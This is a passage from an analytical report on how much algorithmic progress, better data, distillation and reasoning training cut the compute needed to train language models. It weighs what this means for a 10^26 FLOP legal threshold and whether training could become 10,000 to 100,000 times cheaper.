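On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the Transformer accounts for about 72 percent of the revised total and the Chinchilla correction for about 16 percent. The first version also extrapolated to almost 10^23 FLOP, its frontier for 2025. It found a total of 21,400x since 2017, 91 percent of it from the same two changes. The revised total for 2023 is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x. Better data or many small innovations might account for the difference.

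A yearly rate calculated from such gains depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of identical mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers is always 2x, so its yearly growth is zero.

### Do other changes behave the same way?

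Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models could keep improving if developers couldn't get more compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at low compute but helps greatly at high compute. From published results, they estimated that the large gains came from compute-dependent advances: 20x to 50x from the Transformer, 7x to 11x from mixture-of-experts, and 4.8x to 7x from sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the others. The compute-independent advances each gave less than 2x. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in the essay *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain.

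To test the distinction, the team trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. To estimate the efficiency gain from each change, they divided 50,000 by the number of steps the modified model needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If the modified model never reached that loss, they compared how fast the two models reached the modified model's best loss.

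| Change | Predicted type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |

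The first two changes improved with size, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but neither beat the unmodified model on this measure. The supposedly scale-independent changes lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, so they also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction. The experiment is also rough, since sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model at the larger size, which should have given a gain of at least 1x by the team's definition. FlashAttention cut training time by a fifth to a third but hardly changed the number of operations, so it matters little for a FLOP threshold.

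Tuning can easily distort comparisons of optimizers, the rules by which training adjusts a model's parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten optimizers after tuning each carefully. The fastest were 1.4x as efficient as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1x in models with 1.2 billion. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a new variant kept a 20 to 30 percent advantage at 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage grew with longer training. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that gains hold steady if researchers adjust the settings properly as models grow. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that a badly tuned baseline had exaggerated one reported gain roughly tenfold. The remaining gain seemed to grow with model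 size, but the paper rejects any extrapolation beyond its own tiny models.

### How far can small runs be trusted?

Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer runs went up to about 10^18 FLOP, and their LSTM runs stopped short of 10^17. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), Ho finds the main result persuasive but calls the extrapolation to 10^23 FLOP heroic, since it spans five orders of magnitude. The LSTM extrapolation is even longer. If an LSTM needs several hundred times as much compute to match a Transformer run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, researchers have to extrapolate the LSTM curve beyond 10^24 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude past the last measurement.

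When extrapolating over this much compute, a small error in the scaling exponent produces a large error in the gain. Starting from the measured gain of 29x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the formula gives a gain of about 4,500x at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP if the LSTM exponent is 0.067. An exponent of 0.072 would give about 1,300x, and 0.062 about 19,000x. Exponents are hard to estimate that precisely. Published values for the Transformer alone range from 0.092 to 0.154, partly because researchers used different data and tokenizers.

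Tuning adds to the uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues put equal effort into tuning both designs, but researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. Switching off dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could shrink the gap between the designs or change how it scales. Kaplan's rule is a precedent, because later researchers attributed its error partly to the small models used to derive it.

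Other estimates at an intermediate budget partly support the extrapolation. The first version of the paper extrapolated a gain of about 91x for the Transformer in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated 60x in their 2024 study, and Sanderson and colleagues derived 20x to 50x from the translation results in the original Transformer paper, at around 10^19 FLOP. The translation results are only loosely comparable, because the task is different and some of the rival systems were not LSTMs. Still, all three figures are well above the gain in the smallest runs, which supports a steeper curve. They also suggest that the extrapolation may already be too high by a factor of two to four at a budget only about two orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM data.

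Even the extrapolated figures are well below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the state laws. As Epoch AI notes, the paper's "frontier" follows a trend line through notable models, which is close to 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and 2025, or a thousandth of the threshold.

### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

Steven Byrnes uses these results in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* to argue that the familiar eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. If developers had switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, there would have been no new algorithms after the switch. But if the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 compute budgets than at 2018 ones, the statistical method would still yield an extra tenfold algorithmic gain over that period, or about 40 percent a year.

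Byrnes sorts actual progress into five categories:

- Improvements to the learning algorithm itself. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, Byrnes puts these at less than 10x since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.
- Techniques that let models handle long texts. Byrnes considers them very important but cannot put a number on them.
- Optimizations for particular chips and training setups. They save money rather than FLOP, and they have a ceiling, since no chip can be more than fully used.
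- Better data, including text written by experts and by other models.
- Changes such as reinforcement learning and the ability to process images, which add new abilities and which Byrnes does not count as efficiency.

Byrnes's check against nanochat, Karpathy's cheap GPT-2 equivalent, is consistent with this. The estimated 40-fold fall in operations over about seven years works out to only 1.7x a year.

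Several readers objected. One listed 15 techniques in recent models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Byrnes, who had first put the learning-algorithm gain at 3x to 5x, raised it to 10x in the revised post. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the 15 techniques matter but came after the study period, which ends in 2023. The experiment therefore omits gains made after 2023, and its 2.1x a year is not an estimate of the current rate.

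A second objection was that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it. This objection is correct for a compute threshold, because the relevant quantity is the number of operations a developer needs to reach a given capability by any method. A third reader doubted that the statistical method has the flaw Byrnes describes. The reader argued that the dataset includes models with similar compute from different years, so the method should show no progress if the later ones were no better. This is true in principle, but the same reader conceded that compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the result is very noisy.

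### Algorithms or data?

The other explanation for the missing gain is better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 is far more capable than Meta's much older Llama 2, despite having almost the same architecture and training setup. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions resembling the benchmarks. Millidge argues from experience and offers few measurements, but proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets with compute held fixed.

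In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Loss is not comparable across datasets, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one improved compute efficiency by 12.0x, while switching from GPT-2's recipe to that of OLMo 2, an open model, improved it by 3.7x.

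Changing both together gave 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44x. Patel and Han describe the two sources as mostly independent, because adding their effects explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But their compute gains overlap considerably, much as those of the Transformer's components did.

A dispute in the comments on Byrnes's post shows why comparing published models could not settle the matter. Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, while using roughly a tenth of their compute. A commenter took this as evidence of a large algorithmic gain. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the result equally well.

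The argument for data also depends on how researchers measure capability. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, which better training data improves only slightly, so scale-dependent algorithms more likely explain the efficiency gain of 3x a year that it found. Better data could explain much more of the faster gains found in studies based on benchmarks. Epoch AI also observes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain. Ho concludes that data and scale-dependent algorithms are both important, but is not sure that either can account for the measured rates.

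Neither the 12.0x nor the 3.7x is likely to hold at larger budgets. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most because they have little capacity to waste, while large models can absorb mediocre text and need more text overall. If a developer filters too hard, so little text is left that a large model has to be trained on it dozens of times. Their datasets mostly came from the same crawl of the web, so the experiment leaves out synthetic data and data from paid experts, which companies now spend heavily on. The experiment may also undervalue the model recipes, since some of their innovations are meant to keep very large training runs stable.

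### Who receives the gain

If most algorithmic gains grow with compute, a developer with a small budget gets less than the yearly multiple suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the difference using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the total gain was 21,400x, or about 3.5x a year, for a developer whose compute kept up with the frontier. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it was 155x, or about 1.9x a year. Nearly all of the 155x comes from the switch to the Transformer, which won't happen again. Forethought infers that a fixed cap on the size of training runs would remain more effective than a 3x yearly gain implies.

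How much this helps a 10^26 threshold depends on what counts as a small budget. Take a hypothetical new method that is worth 2x at 10^22 FLOP and whose gain rises 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did:

| Budget in FLOP | Gain | Equivalent compute with the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2x | 2 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 | 12x | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^25 | 29x | 2.9 × 10^26 |
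| 10^26 | 70x | 7 × 10^27 |

A university group with 10^22 FLOP gains little, and the leading laboratory extends its lead. But a company with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, can now train a model that used to require almost three times the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 chip prices, a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, which a fairly small company could afford. Scale-dependence therefore protects the threshold much more against developers with very small budgets than against those whose compute is just below it.

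Other forces could widen or narrow the gap. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their innovations secret, which would slow everyone else down. Large laboratories are also better able to discover scale-dependent methods, because a method that looks mediocre in a small run gives little reason to try a large one. According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though frontier-scale runs have become rarer. Josephson answers that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. A small developer can still copy a published method without repeating the search for it.

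Better data has the opposite effect if Patel and Han are right that it helps small models most. Forethought cites research in which data filtering improved models trained with little compute but made those trained with a lot of compute worse. A small developer can also download a well-filtered public dataset for free.

Past algorithms may have favoured large budgets because researchers expected more compute each year and looked for methods that would exploit it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes this as another reading of Gundlach and colleagues' result. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Developers below the threshold would benefit most from such methods.

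## What laboratories report and what single models show

AI companies can measure efficiency gains better than outsiders because they know how much compute their own training runs used and can repeat a run with one thing changed. They publish very little of what they find. The yearly rates they have given are rough, so they are worth checking against individual models whose training costs are fairly well known.

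### The companies' own figures

In January 2025, Amodei guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the cost of training a model of fixed quality was falling by about 4x a year. This is the most widely quoted company figure. He started from a 2020 paper's estimate of 1.68x a year for algorithmic progress and thought the pace had risen significantly since. His figure appears to include better hardware and more efficient engineering, which the 2020 estimate left out. If so, it measures the fall in dollar cost. Dividing it by the 1.4x a year that Heim and Koessler give for chips leaves a fall of about 2.9x a year in the number of operations, close to the 2.7x in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study.

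Amodei also describes the individual improvements behind the yearly rate, saying that leading companies regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x.

Anthropic gave more explicit numbers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which sets out the safeguards it thinks more capable models need. The policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, defined as two years of ordinary progress in one. To estimate ordinary progress, Anthropic multiplied three yearly factors: 4.2x for growth in training compute, 2.8x for better algorithms and 3x for better post-training. The product is about 35x a year.

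Without the growth in compute, Anthropic's figures multiply to 8.4x a year (2.8 × 3), which is close to Ho's best guess of 10x. This agreement means little because Anthropic took the 2.8x from Epoch AI's page on the 2024 study, which Ho co-wrote, and calls the 3x an "informal estimate" without explaining it.

Anthropic has since become less specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has a test for a doubled rate of progress, but uses 3x for compute and 3x for algorithms only as an example calculation. In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that better algorithms account for a large part of recent capability gains, and that models can now do more with the same compute or less. A Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), carried his remarks, which do not include a yearly rate of progress.

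Magic, a much smaller coding-AI company, has published actual measurements in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It reports that one of its models matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations. The run used around half of GPT-3's training compute and cost about $0.5 million. Magic then trained a second model with ten times more compute, for about $4 million. That model predicted held-out text better than any open base model.

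Magic compared its recipe with four open models on three kinds of text, and the compute saving ranged from 15x to 127x. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, it was 48x on private code, 45x on research papers and 127x on worked mathematics. This spread suggests that part of the gain comes from training data that suits particular kinds of text. The comparison does not cover the unpublished recipes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which may be just as efficient. Still, a company without a very large cluster has matched a leading open model using roughly 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the state laws' threshold.

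### DeepSeek-V3 and the $6 million figure

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, caused a similar surprise with a model it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, adapting the model to longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million, which news coverage rounded to "$6 million".

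Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. The published design allows a check. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculates that DeepSeek's chips would have needed to run at only 23 percent of their rated speed to finish the training in the reported time. That rate is, if anything, low, so there is no sign that DeepSeek left out chip hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard scaling formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip hours, which is close to the reported number.

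The $5.576 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and chip purchases. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *DeepSeek Debates* that training a model is only part of American companies' costs too, since Anthropic would not need to raise billions if the tens of millions it spent on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet were its whole cost.

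In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in that range, a $5.6 million run would imply total R&D compute spending of about $25 million to $58 million. A company that copies a published training recipe can avoid some of this spending.

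### How much of the saving was on trend?

The size of V3's saving depends on which model it is compared with. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips, and Sanderson and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to V3's or worse. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the difference in compute at 10x. Meta had released its model only five months before V3, so the equivalent yearly rate would be about 250x. But Llama 3 70B, a smaller model that V3 clearly outperforms, used only twice as much compute as V3. Meta's largest model probably used compute inefficiently.

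Amodei instead compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote, for "a few $10M's". With efficiency improving 4x a year, an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper by then. Amodei judges V3 worse by a further factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have fit the trend. If "a few" means three to five, V3 was about five to nine times cheaper. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor, and the factor of two is his personal judgement. Epoch AI, which has no such stake, also sees V3 as part of an existing trend, in which better techniques and data make models 3x cheaper to develop each year.

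Much of the saving came from extending known techniques. If V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, training it on the same data would have taken 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. This lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations, so it does not help bring a model below a FLOP threshold.

In January 2025 DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a reasoning model, by adding reinforcement learning. Epoch AI reconstructed the main part of this stage from DeepSeek's papers. In each of about 8,000 steps, the model answered perhaps 1,024 questions 64 times each, and its answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, for a total of roughly 2 trillion tokens. At 37 billion active parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of questions per step is a guess and could be half as large.

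Epoch AI estimated the whole cost of going from V3 to R1 at about $1 million. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000 in the journal *Nature*, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. This figure cannot include the cost of V3, whose final training run alone cost 19 times as much.

Training V3 and then using reinforcement learning to turn it into R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 roughly matched on benchmarks. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training, but OpenAI has confirmed neither.

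If the tenfold gap is real, the general trend explains only part of it. OpenAI released GPT-4o about seven months before DeepSeek released V3. Over seven months, a gain of 4x a year amounts to 2.2x, and a gain of 10x a year to 3.8x. The remaining factor of roughly three to five would have to come from differences between the two companies, anything DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models, and errors in the o1 estimate. R1's price is about a thirtieth of o1's, but Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin, so the prices don't measure the difference in training.

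### The gain from reasoning

The step from GPT-4o to o1 was one of the largest efficiency gains on record. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's score. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pre-training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, read off the compute for o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute.

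The estimate on GPQA Diamond was about 9x. Other tests and other pairs of models, including two versions of Claude, gave results between 1x and 100x, with a central estimate of around 10x. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they were built on.

Part of this gain comes from shifting computation from training to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally. If two equal factors multiply to 10x, each is worth about 3x. The gain from reasoning training is permanent, but longer thinking takes extra computation for every answer, since it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer.

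The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. Reasoning helps most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer during training, and benchmarks contain many such tasks. However, the estimate could be too low because the fitted curve ignores other improvements between GPT models.

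Comparing models released years apart avoids the problem of choosing pairs released months apart. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimates from this difference that efficiency improved 2x to 5x a year, which compounds to between 32x and about 3,100x over five years. Even the top of this range is well below the 100,000x that five years at 10x a year would produce. Either progress was slower in the early 2020s, or a single exam does not measure much of it.

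### What distillation saves, and who has paid

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute a developer needs. An early example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Ho's essay, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT, a reduction of about 33x.

Savings across the full range of a modern model's abilities are probably smaller. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates them at several-fold. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens. Distillation was only part of the method, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving. The saving can be far larger on a narrow skill. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, the compute needed for a given score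 fell by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA Diamond.

The same experiment shows how capability drains away as the student model shrinks. AIME is a harder mathematics competition.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
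| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as its teacher on MATH but 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model could be a hundred times smaller than its teacher and keep the same broad set of capabilities.

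DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens of R1's output for this, compared with 14.8 trillion tokens for V3's pre-training. But it relied on having R1 and on Qwen models that Alibaba had already pre-trained. Similarly, anyone who wanted to reproduce DistilBERT without access to BERT would need 103 percent of BERT's compute, not 3 percent. V3's post-training took so few chip hours partly because DeepSeek used answers from an early R1-type model, whose training cost is not included in the $5.576 million.

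Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to catch up but does not by itself extend the frontier. A developer whose strongest model took 10^25 FLOP to train cannot use distillation to get a stronger one from the same amount of compute. Owners of the strongest models can also restrict access to them, though this is hard while selling them to the public. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, and says one of them, MiniMax, collected more than 13 million exchanges.

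### Where the savings go

A company that learns to train the same model for a tenth of the compute can save the money or train a better model. Amodei writes that companies spend the gains entirely on smarter models, limited only by their finances, because more capable models are so valuable. OpenAI's history fits this. Each full generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. As Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue the pattern. (Transformer is a news site, named after the model design.)

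OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reasoning techniques. Developers had typically spent 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training, for example $200 million and $2 million. With the new techniques, they could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

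OpenAI could in principle have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better one, but that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time. Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at programming, and OpenAI seems to have chosen the smaller model because it could finish it sooner. Its projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

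Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief because companies were increasing reinforcement learning so fast that it would soon take up a large share of any training budget. Further growth would then require larger runs again. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, Epoch AI predicted that the model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still shows that a leading company will release a flagship model with a smaller training run when a new method makes that the quickest way to improve. A compute threshold therefore identifies a developer's largest models, which do not always include its best.

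### The largest jumps on record

Amodei's top category of improvement, about 10x, is typical of the largest gains from a single idea. The Transformer is usually rated the largest. Josephson's summary puts it at 10x to 50x, though Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to several hundred-fold at large compute budgets. A 2023 study by Tom Davidson and colleagues, also listed by Ho, puts most individual post-training techniques at 5x to 30x.

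| Jump | Gain | Orders of magnitude | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over earlier designs | 10x–50x | 1.0–1.7 | Grows with the compute budget |
| Reasoning models | About 10x (1x–100x) | 1.0 (0–2.0) | About half comes from longer thinking |
| Single post-training techniques | Usually 5x–30x | 0.7–1.5 | Varies by task |
| DistilBERT | About 33x | 1.5 | Requires the original BERT |
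| DeepSeek-V3 over Llama 3.1 405B | About 10x | 1.0 | Many changes, and an inefficient rival |
| Magic over DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 50x (45x–127x) | 1.7 (1.7–2.1) | Many changes, measured on text prediction |

A 10,000x drop is 200 times larger than a 50x gain, and a 100,000x drop is 2,000 times larger. To reach even the lower figure, developers would need four separate 10x improvements, or between two and three 50x improvements, and the gains would have to multiply in full. Gains did not multiply in full in the experiments on Transformer components and on training data. The largest gains in the table also built up over time. The Transformer's advantage grew over years as companies raised their budgets, and Magic's 50x combines a long series of improvements that outsiders learned of on a single day.

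## Could training become 10,000 to 100,000 times cheaper at once?

In this scenario, the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by 10,000x to 100,000x within about a year. If that training takes 10^26 FLOP today, it would take 10^22 FLOP after a 10,000x drop and 10^21 after a 100,000x drop. At a steady gain of 3x a year, drops of this size take about 8.4 and 10.5 years. At 10x a year they take 4 and 5 years, and at the rate in the title of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, about 2.2 and 2.8 years.

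### From operations to dollars

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the price of a run at the threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* He assumed that a developer uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, gets 40 percent of that speed, and pays $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Clark added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs, which brings the total to about $104 million.

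That was in 2024. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an improvement of about 1.3x a year in computing speed per dollar. If rental prices have fallen to match, the same run costs roughly $50 million at the end of 2026.

| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at Clark's 2024 price | $104 million | $10,400 | $1,040 |
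| Rough cost at the end of 2026 | $50 million | $5,000 | $500 |
| Time on one server with eight H100s, without failures | About 500 years | 18 days | 43 hours |

These figures cover chip rental for one training run, not the research behind it.

### The brain as an existence proof

The argument for a new kind of learning algorithm that needs far less compute is based on the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, predicts that someone will eventually train human-level AI from scratch with 1,000 times less compute than developers were using for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which he puts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the prediction is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 5,000 times less than 10^26. He also expects researchers to use perhaps ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which is almost exactly 10^22 FLOP at the speed Clark assumes.

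The calculation behind this is in Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, 10^13 to 10^15 times a second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each crossing, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Byrnes prefers the low end of both ranges and treats 10^14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card of 2023, performs about 8 × 10^13.

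Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^14 FLOP per second performs about 10^23 FLOP in that time. The middle of Carlsmith's range gives 10^24 FLOP, and the full range gives 10^22 to 10^26. At the top of the range, the brain uses as much compute as the legal threshold, so there is no saving.

Even 10^23 FLOP is only 1,000 times below the threshold. For a 10,000x drop, an AI would have to be ten times as efficient as the brain, by Byrnes's figure. He thinks that is easy, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but takes far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Byrnes guesses that writing the algorithm directly would reduce the compute for a lifetime by a factor of about 100,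 to 10^21 FLOP, which would make the drop 100,000x. He says he is giving this factor without justification, so the larger drop rests on the calculator analogy.

When Byrnes wrote in 2023, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, 3,000 times his bound.

Memory is another weak point. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. The researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards because of memory. Needing that many cards would make training more expensive and easier to notice, but it would not add operations, so the run would still fall below a FLOP threshold.

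If the estimate of the brain's speed is about right, the comparison shows that a learning system can reach human-level ability with far fewer than 10^26 operations. The brain's design must also be fairly compact, since it has to fit in the genome. But the comparison can't be used to predict when researchers will discover such a design. Neuroscientists and AI researchers have worked on the problem for decades without solving it, and Byrnes's guess in 2025 was "probably 5 to 25 years".

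The brain also has different abilities from a 10^26 FLOP language model. Thirty years of experience do not give a person a working knowledge of most published science. Byrnes accepts this, and expects brain-like AI to be good at working things out and to read up on a subject when it needs to. If a regulator is worried about a capability that depends on wide knowledge, this reading would add to the compute needed.

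Byrnes also does not expect language models to become 10,000 times cheaper. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he takes their modest gains since 2018 as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency an approach allows. On that view, a very large drop in cost requires a different approach.

### Does learning from less data save compute?

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that most ways of learning from less data use more computation. If that is right, the difference in data doesn't imply that a much more efficient algorithm exists.

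Part of the gap comes from an unfair comparison, because a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent well over a decade learning how objects move. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects that people would normally recognise in a simple video game. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

Size explains more of the brain's data efficiency. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, so if a synapse is like a parameter, the brain is a very large model trained on little data. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a larger model needs less data to reach the same loss, but training such a large model on so little data wastes compute. Evolution could add synapses more easily than it could lengthen childhood. AI developers have had plenty of text but not enough chips, so they have trained smaller models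 on more data.

Game-playing AI also uses extra compute to learn from less data. EfficientZero V2 scores above the human baseline on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play. It learns a model of each game and uses it to simulate many possible moves, which takes a lot of computation for every real move. Some methods save both data and compute, but the savings are modest. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on artificial grid patterns before giving it any text, and it then learned 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

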